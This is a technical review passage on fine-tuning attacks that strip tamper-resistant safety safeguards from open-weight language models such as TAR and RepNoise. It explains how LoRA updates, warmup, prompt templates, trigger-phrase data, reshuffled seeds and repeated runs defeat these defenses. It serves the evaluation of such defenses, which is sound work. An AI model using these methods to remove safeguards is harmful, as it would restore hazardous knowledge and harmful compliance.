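A well-tuned attack can still fail because it stops too early. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice that Carlini and others gave in 2019 for testing defenses against adversarial examples. The advice was to plot an attack's success against its number of steps and check that doubling the steps does not help, because few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning.

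Zloczower's team applied this check to six defenses: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method based on sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to keep its behaviour under small changes to its weights. These cover three of the four loss templates. The team built each defense on four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B) and attacked every defended model at three peak learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, for a total of 72 runs. They also ran 12 attacks on the undefended models for comparison.

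Each run was a LoRA attack that trained the model for three epochs on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, for a total of 3,375 steps. The team saved 21 checkpoints per run. They used StrongREJECT to score each checkpoint's replies to 1,000 new harmful requests and measured its general capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes through the data, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

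The attacker did not always have to sacrifice capability. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, and accuracy on the capability questions also rose, from 45.1% to 53.7%. In other runs the attacker paid a price:

- With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while capability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%.
- With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would score on four-option questions.

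In the VAA case, more training eventually made the model less useful to the attacker. But an attacker can keep an earlier checkpoint, so evaluators need to check every saved checkpoint, not only the last.

VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness never rising above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. Some of this apparent safety may reflect a weaker model, since the defended model's capability score was 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the original, and fell to 37.8% at the highest learning rate. It still withstood the full attack, but VAA did not protect the other three models in the same way, so the result seems to depend on the combination of defense and model.

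The "all 72 runs" result is easier to reach than it sounds, because an increase of 0.022 counts as much as one of 0.520. The similar final scores on Llama-3.1 are stronger evidence that the defenses failed. Most of the failures also did not require exceptionally long training. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, which ended at step 1,125, and over the same range of training text as in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defenses mostly delay the attack, but in many of these runs the delay was short.

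The curves do not show the minimum number of steps an attacker needs. Every run had a warmup of 337 steps, so after 100 steps the learning rate had reached only about 30% of its peak, and the sum of the learning rates over those steps was about 15% of what it would have been without a warmup. An attacker who planned a shorter run could use a shorter warmup and might succeed sooner.

Each of the 72 runs used a single random seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks, so they don't replicate one another. The average over all the runs is unlikely to depend on one seed, but the VAA result on Zephyr could. The study also used only one harmful dataset, and the attacker repeated the same examples after the first pass. New examples might have raised harmfulness further. For four of the defenses, including VAA, the team had chosen the settings using the same questions that measured capability,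 which may make those models look somewhat more capable than they are.

Even the full attack was small compared with pretraining. It ran for 3,375 steps with eight examples each, and the study limited examples to 512 tokens, so it processed at most 13.8 million tokens. Developers train models of this kind on trillions. Tamirisa and colleagues assume only that an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, so attacks many times longer than this one would still fit their assumption.

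*Deep Ignorance* compiled the longest fine-tuning attacks in earlier work on models with more than a billion parameters and found that its own used the most steps and the most distinct examples. It warns that these figures cover the whole run, which may be much longer than the attack needed to succeed. When a defense fails, the point at which the capability returned is therefore more informative than the total number of steps. The total gives only a lower bound on how well a defense that holds can resist that attack.

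## Full-parameter and low-rank updates

An attacker can train all of a model's weights or, with LoRA, only a small correction added to them. TAR training simulated only full-parameter attacks, so a LoRA attack tests whether the protection depends on the type of update.

### What LoRA changes

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. For each matrix W that the attacker adapts, LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

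$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The rank r limits the correction to r independent directions, and the constant α sets its scale. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the model behaves exactly as released.

At rank 16, A and B together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 trainable numbers. W holds about 16.8 million, or 128 times as many. The LoRA attacks in TAR's test suite use this rank and adapt all seven large matrices in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They train about 42 million numbers in total, roughly 0.5% of the model's eight billion weights.

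Training fewer weights matters most to attackers with limited hardware. AdamW stores two running averages for every trainable weight, so a full-parameter attack on this model requires 16 billion extra numbers, while the LoRA attack requires only 84 million. After training, the attacker can add the correction to W to get an ordinary model of the original size.

### LoRA against TAR

Protection against full-parameter attacks does not automatically extend to LoRA. TAR trains only against the changes that AdamW makes in 64 full-parameter steps, and a LoRA run takes a different path. Full-parameter fine-tuning could in principle reach any weights that LoRA can reach, but that would guarantee protection against LoRA only if the defense resisted every possible change to the weights.

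In the biosecurity tests, the protection against full-parameter attacks mostly did not extend to LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge "varying robustness" to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. Qi and colleagues write that the developers' own results already showed LoRA largely breaking TAR, and they replicated the failure on the corrected model. Each LoRA attack in the suite has a full-parameter counterpart with the same text, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, so the two can be compared directly.

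TAR also did not clearly withstand the full-parameter version of the attack that Qi's team examined. TAR's developers had originally reported that this attack restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%, but the best of Qi's five reruns exceeded 60%. LoRA's advantage may therefore be partly that it succeeds more reliably.

TAR's failure against LoRA attacks may also be less complete in other subjects. TAR resisted 23 of 24 attacks in the earlier chemical suite, so if that suite contained the same two LoRA attacks as the later one, TAR must have resisted at least one of them.

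In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also attacked TAR with full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Models with TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed from one initialization and fail from another. LoRA has a source of randomness that full-parameter fine-tuning lacks, the starting values of its A matrix, so a single failed LoRA run is weak evidence that a defense resists LoRA.

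Tamirisa and colleagues suggest adding LoRA attacks to the defense's training. This looks technically simple, since TAR needs only the attacked weights and can obtain them by adding the LoRA correction to the original weights. However, the evidence they cite is their patch against retain-then-forget, an attack that rearranged the training text but still used full-parameter updates. The patch is therefore weak evidence of how well 64 simulated LoRA steps would protect against a longer LoRA attack.

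### Two possible explanations

These experiments establish that LoRA can defeat TAR, but the reason is still a matter of conjecture. One possibility is that LoRA avoids the gradient spike at the start of fine-tuning, which Qi's team avoided with a longer warmup. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W′, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,GA^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G$$

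Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero and the first step changes only B. AdamW moves each entry of B by about the learning rate η, but this change is multiplied by the small random numbers in A before it affects W′. With a common choice of starting values and the scale used in TAR's tests (α/r = 2), a typical weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix initially moves by about 0.07η per step, compared with about η in full-parameter fine-tuning.

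Over the first ten steps, LoRA without warmup therefore moves a typical weight by about 0.7η. This is close to the 0.55η under Qi's longer warmup and far below the 10η of a full-parameter attack without warmup, so LoRA's small early updates may have an effect similar to warmup.

This arithmetic does not prove the explanation. Qi and colleagues plotted the spike only for full-parameter runs, and the size of each weight's change is an imperfect measure of its effect on the model. LoRA concentrates its changes in a few directions, where many small changes can add up.

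Those directions could themselves be the reason for the failure. A plain gradient step on B changes the full matrix by

$$\Delta W'=-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2}GA^{\top}A$$

which is the full gradient restricted to the 16 directions in A. TAR learned to keep the attacker's loss high along paths that follow the full gradient, and nothing in its training required the loss to stay high along these restricted paths.

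An evaluator could help separate the two explanations by raising LoRA's learning rate until its first steps change the model as much as those of a full-parameter attack. If the spike returned and the attack began to fail, LoRA's small early updates would be the likelier cause of its success. If LoRA still succeeded, the direction of its updates would probably matter more. The evaluator would also need to run the same attacks on an undefended model, since a high learning rate can ruin a run even without a defense.

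### Training against generated LoRA patches

In *AntiDote* (2026), Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train their defense against low-rank changes, although they name full-parameter fine-tuning as a threat it should withstand. There is less reason to expect robustness to transfer from low-rank to full-parameter attacks than the reverse, because a full-parameter attack can make changes of much higher rank than any the defense was trained against.

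AntiDote replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a second neural network, called a hypernetwork. It takes the model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and produces a LoRA patch in a single pass. Training alternates between two phases:

- With the defended model fixed, the hypernetwork learns to produce patches that make the model prefer a harmful reply to a safe one.
- With the hypernetwork fixed, the defended model learns to prefer the safe reply even with the patch applied. The program also removes the patch and trains the model on ordinary tasks, so that it stays useful.

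Generating a patch with the hypernetwork takes far less computation than fine-tuning the model, and the defender can calculate gradients through the whole process, whereas TAR has to treat the attacker's change as a constant. But a generated patch differs from a real LoRA attack because the hypernetwork makes a new patch for each prompt, while fine-tuning produces one fixed correction that has to work for every prompt.

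Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on data that was 20% harmful and 80% harmless. Afterwards, 5.1% to 9.8% of the defended models' outputs were unsafe, compared with 31.5% to 44.2% for models given only standard supervised fine-tuning. They also ran 52 red-teaming attacks, ranging from jailbreak prompts to direct changes to the weights, and AntiDote kept harmfulness low against most of them.

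These results are evidence that training on generated patches can protect against actual fine-tuning. They do not show that this protection transfers from low-rank to full-parameter updates, because the main paper does not state which type of update the fine-tuning tests used and discusses no separate result for full-parameter attacks. If the tests used LoRA, the defense was tested on the same type of update it was trained on.

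*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, a defense that simulates 300 full-parameter steps and reuses the resulting weight change for many defensive updates. Its developers argue that most earlier defenses were designed with parameter-efficient attacks in mind. They tested several of these defenses against full-parameter fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, and measured how often the attacked models gave harmful answers to prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

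| Defense | Unsafe outputs in AntiDote's tests, Qwen2.5 with 0.6 billion parameters | Harmful answers in PATCHER's full-parameter tests, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised fine-tuning | 31.5% | 56.0% |
| Vaccine | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Booster | 8.1% | 57.4% |
| TAR | 24.1% | 91.2% |
| AntiDote | 5.1% | Not tested |
| PATCHER | Not tested | 18.2% |

Booster cut unsafe outputs by about three quarters in AntiDote's tests but gave no benefit in PATCHER's. If AntiDote used LoRA, PATCHER's use of full-parameter updates could explain the difference. But the two studies also used different test questions, graders and training procedures, and each team ran the competing defenses itself. TAR's result also suggests that update type doesn't explain everything, since TAR was designed to resist full-parameter attacks but had the highest rate of harmful answers in PATCHER's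 full-parameter tests.

Zloczower and colleagues showed that long LoRA attacks can also defeat Booster and Vaccine, but they did not test AntiDote. A direct test of transfer would run LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning attacks on AntiDote, using the same data and the best learning rate for each, and repeat both attacks on the undefended model.

### Novelty and raw strength

LoRA probably did not defeat TAR just by being a stronger attack in general. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain et al.), which tested mostly models with no added defense, found that LoRA and full-parameter updates did about equal damage on average.

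LoRA attacks may be weaker than full-parameter attacks at the same learning rate. PATCHER also tested LoRA attacks, at rank 32, on a model with standard safety fine-tuning. They did little damage at the lower learning rate, but at the higher one the model gave harmful answers 67.5% of the time. This fits the calculation that LoRA's early steps change the weights less. TAR's LoRA attacks used the same learning rates as their full-parameter counterparts, so they had no advantage from larger steps.

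RMU is a useful comparison for TAR because it trained against no simulated attacks. It averaged 64.9% over the 26 biosecurity attacks, so it must have averaged at least 64% over the 24 full-parameter attacks, even if both LoRA attacks restored the undefended model's 70.5%. TAR averaged no more than about 36% over the same 24 attacks, assuming that neither LoRA attack pushed it below chance. Full-parameter fine-tuning was therefore a strong attack in general, and TAR had become much better at resisting it. LoRA could succeed against TAR without being a stronger attack, as long as it avoided whatever TAR had learned to block.

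PATCHER shows a similar pattern. It reduced harmful answers from 56.0% to 18.2% under the full-parameter attack, but only from 67.5% to 61.0% under the LoRA attack at the higher learning rate. The LoRA attack was somewhat stronger against the standard model, so attack strength may explain part of the change. However, the two attacks differed by only 11.5 points on the standard model, compared with 42.8 points on the defended one.

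LoRA therefore succeeded more because it was new to TAR than because it was strong. Novelty alone was not enough, since most of the Adadelta and SGD attacks were also new to TAR and failed, but LoRA was also strong enough to restore the suppressed knowledge.

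## Prompt templates and data formats

The result of a fine-tuning attack depends on the format of the attacker's training data, such as running text, question-and-answer pairs or conversations in French, and on the format of the questions that evaluators ask afterwards. The training format affects the weights that the attack produces, while the test format affects only how much of the model's knowledge or behaviour the evaluators see. If evaluators change both formats at once, they cannot tell which one was responsible for the result.

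### What a chat template does

A language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers make it behave as an assistant by training it on conversations in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The software that runs the model puts the same tokens around every user message, following a format called the chat template.

Take a harmless question:

> Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide C. Nitrogen D. Helium. Answer:

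Without a template, the model receives only these words, and the most natural next token is a letter. A template puts markers before and after the same words to open and close the user's turn, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A token for the start of the text usually comes first. With the template, the model is more likely to reply in a sentence that names carbon dioxide somewhere in the middle.

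The markers can also affect refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that in safety-trained models from several families, the internal activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If refusals depend partly on that marker, removing the template could weaken them without changing the weights. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests for this by replacing the trained template with a plain one that begins with five fixed exchanges about neutral facts.

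### The two TAR biosecurity checkpoints

The standard WMDP test uses no chat template and takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer. TAR-Bio-v1, the first biosecurity checkpoint that TAR's developers released, scored about 25% on this test, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions inside Llama-3's chat template. The model mostly replied in free text, so the researchers had GPT-4o and human readers identify which option each reply chose, and counted a reply with no clear choice as wrong. Accuracy rose above 45% whether GPT-4o or the human readers judged the replies. Nobody had fine-tuned the model, so the released weights must still have contained much of the tested knowledge.

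This test changed the template and how answers were read, and it added the start-of-text token, which the standard test leaves out. In an appendix, Qi's team varied the template and the token separately and scored every answer by its letter.

| Accuracy on biosecurity questions | Neither | Template only | Start token only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 71.1% | 56.5% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
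| TAR-Bio-v1 | 24.0% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| TAR-Bio-v2 | 28.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% |

Adding the start token alone raised TAR-Bio-v1's accuracy by almost 16 points, compared with 6 for the template, although the token has no content and most users never see it. Together, the token and template brought accuracy to 35.4%, so reading the free text probably accounts for the other 10 points or more.

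The template lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 15 to 23 points, although its knowledge was unchanged. A model that starts its reply with a phrase such as "The correct answer is" has not yet given the answer letter when its answer is read. Scores in different formats are therefore comparable only relative to the undefended model's score in the same format. TAR-Bio-v1 retained none of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy in the standard format, 31% with the start token, and 41% with both changes.

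Hossain and colleagues had a similar problem with a TAR model on MMLU-Pro. In 22% of its replies, the model wrote out an option instead of the letter the prompt asked for, and the automatic grader marked these replies wrong. Using a language model as the grader raised the score from 18% to 24%. On a capability benchmark, this kind of error makes a defense look more damaging than it is, while on WMDP it would make the defense look safer than it is.

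TAR-Bio-v2, the corrected model, stayed near chance in all four conditions, and its accuracy did not rise sharply when Qi's team read its free-text answers. However, its answers to ordinary biology questions were already garbled with neither the template nor the start token, at a perplexity of 16.4, and they got worse in the other formats. Perplexity rose to 45.0 with the template, 91.6 with the start token and 59.0 with both, while the undefended model's perplexity never exceeded 6.0.

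The start token also reduced TAR-Bio-v2's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 21.1% to zero, while the undefended model's score barely changed. TAR-Bio-v2 is therefore still very sensitive to format, even though its WMDP score is not. That WMDP score may be low partly because the model breaks down when a question concerns biology, so evaluators should check the fluency of harmless answers in every format they use to test for hazardous knowledge.

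### Whether unlearning carries over to other formats

TAR-Bio-v1 looked safest on multiple-choice questions. Other unlearning methods have the opposite weakness. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget facts about 200 famous people and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Rejection tuning trains a model to reply that it doesn't know, while gradient ascent makes it worse at predicting passages about the people it is meant to forget.

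| Fall in the probability of the correct answer | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning, trained on questions and answers | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Gradient ascent, trained on running text | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |

Rejection tuning worked best on questions that resembled its training data and hardly at all on multiple choice. Gradient ascent carried over well from running text to direct questions but poorly to the last two formats. Ye and colleagues explain that training lowers the probability of a name or date but not of the letter "B", so the model can still use the fact to pick the right option.

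Rejection tuning also reduced the probability of correct direct answers by 48% for people the model was supposed to remember. Much of the 58% reduction therefore seems to come from a general tendency not to answer questions in that format.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found stronger forgetting on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. Forgetting dropped sharply when questions about a claim were worded differently from those used in training. *DUET* (2026) tested whether a model that had unlearned material about Harry Potter could still continue passages about him. Unlearning worked best on this test when the training questions were rewritten as statements. A developer can therefore broaden a defense by training on more formats, but an evaluator can then no longer treat those formats as held out.

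The scoring method also affects whether a safeguard appears to have survived a fine-tuning attack. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models and scored the same biosecurity questions twice, by the most probable letter and by the most probable answer text. The models tended to recover their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text. This difference was particularly clear for models treated with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes forget-set text less probable.

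This gap may mean that the knowledge returned in a form the model can recognize but not produce, or that the attack taught the model something about answering multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues found evidence that the second can happen. They wrote multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU, an unlearning dataset, and fine-tuned a model released before TOFU existed. Training on 100 to 500 of these questions substantially improved the model's accuracy on the others, although a question about one invented author should contain no information about another.

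The attacks on TAR largely avoid this problem because Qi's team fine-tuned on continuous prose and tested with multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuning could not have taught the model the test's format, so the recovered accuracy is better evidence that the model recovered knowledge.

### Attack data that changes form

An attacker can also keep the harmful content of a dataset and change how it is presented. *TAMPERBENCH* includes four such attacks, which were on average roughly as harmful as plain ones. All four start from the same collection of harmful requests and answers as the plain attack:

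- Translation puts the examples into another language, in this case French.
- An altered style surrounds each request with neutral framing.
- A trigger phrase adds fixed, innocuous wording to the requests and replies, so that the model can learn to comply when the phrase appears.
- Competing instructions add a demand that pulls against the model's training to refuse.

The last three come from work on commercial fine-tuning services, where an attacker has to get the data past the provider's checks. In that work, only 2% of the training examples were harmful. An attacker who holds the weights faces no such checks, so Hossain and colleagues used only harmful examples.

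A defense trained on plain questions and answers may well not withstand all four. A trigger phrase lets the attacker train the model to comply when the phrase appears, while leaving its response to plain requests almost unchanged. If the defense checks the attacked model only on plain requests, its training loss does not penalize this. Competing instructions exploit the model's general ability to follow instructions, which a defender cannot simply suppress because the retain loss is meant to preserve it.

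Translation into French changes nearly all the tokens, so whether protection carries over depends on whether the defense changed something the model uses in both languages. This sharing between languages can also help an attacker. Hossain's team cites work by Poppi and colleagues in which fine-tuning in one language weakened safety in others.

*TAMPERBENCH* doesn't measure these mechanisms separately. Its translation attack updates all the weights, while the other three use LoRA, so each would fairly be compared with the plain attack of the same update type. The attacker also searches over three templates: plain text, an instruction-and-response layout and a generic chat layout. This search helps find a strong attack but doesn't show how much the template contributed.

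Harmless training data can also weaken refusals, and its form seems to matter. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA on several ordinary datasets. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points. Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, weakened them in 15 runs, with a median rise of 15 points. Single-task datasets mostly had little effect. The datasets differ in content as well as form, so the comparison does not prove that the instruction format causes the damage.

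### Crossing the two formats

To separate the effects of training and test formats, an evaluator can fine-tune one copy of the model in each training format and test every copy in every test format. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with five templates, using three seeds for each, and tested each resulting model with all five templates. The table gives the share of 400 harmful requests that received a fully harmful answer, for the three templates that use Llama 2's chat markers.

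| Template used in fine-tuning | Tested with plain chat template | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain chat template | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

Each test column has its highest value where fine-tuning used the same template as the test. Fine-tuning with a safety prompt (a standing instruction to be safe) in place undermined that prompt far more than fine-tuning without it did.

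For two formats, the average effect of a match is

$$M=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{11}-y_{21})+(y_{22}-y_{12})\big]$$

where y_ij is the harm after training in format i and testing in format j. Each bracket keeps the test format fixed, so a difference in difficulty between the tests cancels out. With the plain template as format 1 and the safety prompt as format 2, M is 10.6 percentage points. The averages for the two test columns, using the same four results, are almost equal at 8.9% and 9.6%. An evaluator who looked only at those averages would conclude that the safety prompt made no difference at test time, although it reduced harmful answers from 11.00% to 1.08% in the model fine-tuned with the plain template.

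Lyu and colleagues recommend that businesses that fine-tune a model in good faith and control how customers use it leave the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and add it afterwards. This does not protect open weights, because an attacker controls the prompt format during both fine-tuning and use. The table also shows that evaluators of tamper resistance can mistake an effective attack for a failure if they test the model with a different template from the one used in fine-tuning. The same mathematics data raised harmful answers by 8 points in the plain template and by 42 in the Alpaca wording, so whether a dataset is harmless also depends on the template.

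Feng's team applied a similar design to unlearning. They fine-tuned copies of two models, one unlearned on multiple-choice questions and the other on running text, on retain-set data in both formats. Recovering the unlearned knowledge tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning format matched the unlearning format. But the first model was unlearned with NPO and the second with RMU, so the method changed along with the format. Using one method for both formats would remove this confound.

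A grid for a tamper-resistant safeguard needs some further controls:

- A row without fine-tuning shows what a new test format reveals by itself. It would have exposed TAR-Bio-v1 before any attack, and it would show how much of RepNoise's recovery after harmless fine-tuning came from the changed prompt format.
- The undefended model, trained and tested in the same way, shows how hard each test format is.
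- A row trained on multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject shows how much of a recovery comes from learning the test format.
- Attacks with a trigger phrase need test questions with and without the phrase, since a test that omits it could miss the harm.

The questions should cover the same facts in every column. To do this, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) keeps the wording of each multiple-choice question but removes the options and replaces the correct letter with the answer text. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) makes smaller changes, asking the same multiple-choice questions in six layouts that differ in details such as line breaks or a reminder that the model may say it doesn't know. If accuracy varies a lot between those layouts, a difference of similar size between two attacks is weak evidence that one is stronger.

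If accuracy is high throughout a column, including the row without fine-tuning, the knowledge was already accessible through that test format. If it is high throughout a row, the attack has restored the knowledge across formats. High accuracy only where the fine-tuning and test formats match suggests that the attack changed the model's behaviour in just that format. An attacker could still use the model in that format, so the worst-case figure for the safeguard is the highest accuracy in the grid.

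Extra test formats take much less computation than extra training formats, because they need no new fine-tuning. Four training formats and five test formats give 20 combinations but require only four fine-tuning runs on the defended model and four on the undefended one, not counting repeats with other seeds.

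## Random seeds and training code

Two runs of the same attack can give different results even with the same data, optimizer, update type and prompt format. One reason is the seed, the number that initializes the random number generator and so determines every random choice in the run. Another is the training code, because two programs can implement the same settings differently.

### What a seed controls

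In fine-tuning, the seed mainly controls the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples. Full-parameter fine-tuning of a released language model usually adds no new weights, so most of the randomness comes from the data order.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times across four language tasks, changing only the seeds for the starting weights and the data order. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. Fixing the starting weights reduced this only to 6.6, and fixing the data order reduced it to 6.7, so either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together. On the three tasks with small datasets, some runs did about as well as always giving the most common answer. On the fourth task, which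 had 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points.

Small differences early in training can grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network identically except for a small disturbance to one copy's weights. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, but the same disturbance had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Longer warmup and larger batches made training more stable. Pretrained models were far more stable than untrained ones, though early disturbances still mattered most during language-model fine-tuning. The experiments did not involve safeguards, but the results fit the behaviour of TAR, whose gradients spike in the first few steps and which failed reliably once the attacker used a longer warmup.

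The order of the examples also affects how much each one counts. One of the attacks on RepNoise goes through 1,000 examples once, in 250 steps of four examples. The learning rate rises over the first tenth of the run and then falls to zero along a cosine curve. The last 25 steps contribute only about 0.2% of the summed learning rate, so the last hundred examples hardly change the model, and the seed determines which examples those are.

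Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same result. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), multiplying one weight by 1.001 early in a long training run made two networks disagree on 5.14% of their predictions, compared with 5.19% for different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first step had a similar effect. These networks started from random weights, so fine-tuning is probably less sensitive. Still, an evaluator who reruns an attack on different hardware may get a different outcome.

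### Five runs of the same attack

The RepNoise developers' evaluation code had no randomness. It presented the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most probable next token when generating test answers, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the developers' model, data, settings, code and harmfulness classifier, but turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times with different seeds.

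At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, and Qi's team reproduced them by turning shuffling off again, but the defense failed with other orders of the same examples.

Qi's team also repeated three of TAR's published attacks five times each. All three were full-parameter attacks of 1,000 steps on the Pile biology passages. Because TAR's data loader could override the chosen seed, the team shuffled the passages before loading them.

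| Attack on TAR | Biosecurity accuracy reported by TAR's developers | Best of five new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 32, constant learning rate | No recovery | Above 60% |
| Batch size 64, constant learning rate | About 45% | Above 60% |
| Batch size 64, 30-step warmup | No recovery | Above 60% |

An accuracy of 60% is about three quarters of the way from chance accuracy to the undefended model's accuracy. Here too, the published results fell within the range of the new runs.

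Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that data order matters in long attacks when the losses in their own five reshuffled runs began to diverge after 500 steps. Before then, they saw consistent resistance across orders in nearly all their attacks. Their revised results average three seeds per attack.

This is good evidence that TAR's resistance to most of its 500-step attacks does not depend on a lucky order. But an attacker can continue to 1,000 steps, which doubles the computation and gives an attack that usually fails at 500 steps some chance of succeeding. The attacker can also repeat the longer attack. By Qi's estimates, five 1,000-step runs at batch size 64 take less than twice the computation of the team's single attack with TAR's retain set.

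### A standard trainer instead of the developers' own

RepNoise and TAR each came with a custom trainer, the program that runs the fine-tuning loop. Qi's team repeated the attacks with trainers from Hugging Face, whose libraries are widely used for language models, and kept the same nominal settings. The attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and successful, leaving the model as vulnerable as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became generally more stable and successful.

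For RepNoise, one known difference is loss masking, which determines the tokens that count toward the loss. Examples in a batch differ in length, so the program fills the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. RepNoise's attack code scored the prompt, the reply and the padding:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{n_p+n_r+n_{\text{pad}}}\left(\sum_{\text{prompt}}\ell_t+\sum_{\text{reply}}\ell_t+\sum_{\text{padding}}\ell_t\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}}=\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{\text{reply}}\ell_t$$

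Here ℓ_t is the loss on token t, and n_p, n_r and n_pad are the numbers of prompt, reply and padding tokens. Qi's team used the second loss, which is computed only on the reply tokens. If an example has 20 prompt tokens, 60 reply tokens and 120 padding tokens, only 30% of the terms in the first loss train the model to give the harmful answer. The rest train it to predict the prompt and the padding, which does little to help the attacker.

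Masking may not explain the whole difference for RepNoise. Qi's team also sampled the test answers at random in their own code, while the original code always took the most probable token. Both sets of attacks used harmful examples that the developers had selected by individual safety labels instead of a majority vote. The source dataset contains repeated questions with conflicting labels, so some of the attack data may not have been harmful.

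The cause is less clear for TAR. Qi's team computed the loss on every token except padding, to match the original attack, so the difference does not come from leaving out the prompt. Gradient clipping is a possible explanation. By default, Hugging Face's trainer scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds 1. If TAR's own code did not do this, clipping would have limited the effect of the initial gradient spike on AdamW's later steps. Running the standard trainer with clipping switched off would test this.

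Mistakes in attack code tend to make a defense look stronger than it is, because a faulty attack usually does less damage and a developer who sees the safeguard hold has little reason to look for a bug. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend attack software that many people have used and tested. Real attackers are also likely to use such software rather than write their own. Hossain and colleagues built *TAMPERBENCH* on Hugging Face's training software, so its attacks do not depend on each defense developer's own trainer.

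### The average run and the best of several

Suppose an attack succeeds in 20% of runs. If the runs are independent, all five of an attacker's attempts fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For success probability p and k attempts,

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each run independently succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of k = 5 runs succeeds is about 67%. Suppose a failed run leaves biosecurity accuracy at 30% and a successful one restores it to 65%. The average over many runs is then 37%, which is the expected result for an attacker who tries once. An attacker who can try five times and keep the most capable model can expect about 53.5%.

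A few failed runs are weak evidence that an attack rarely succeeds. By the same formula, if an attack fails in all k runs, success rates up to 1 − 0.05^(1/k) remain plausible at the 95% confidence level.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one success when p = 20% | Highest plausible success rate if every run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 49% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
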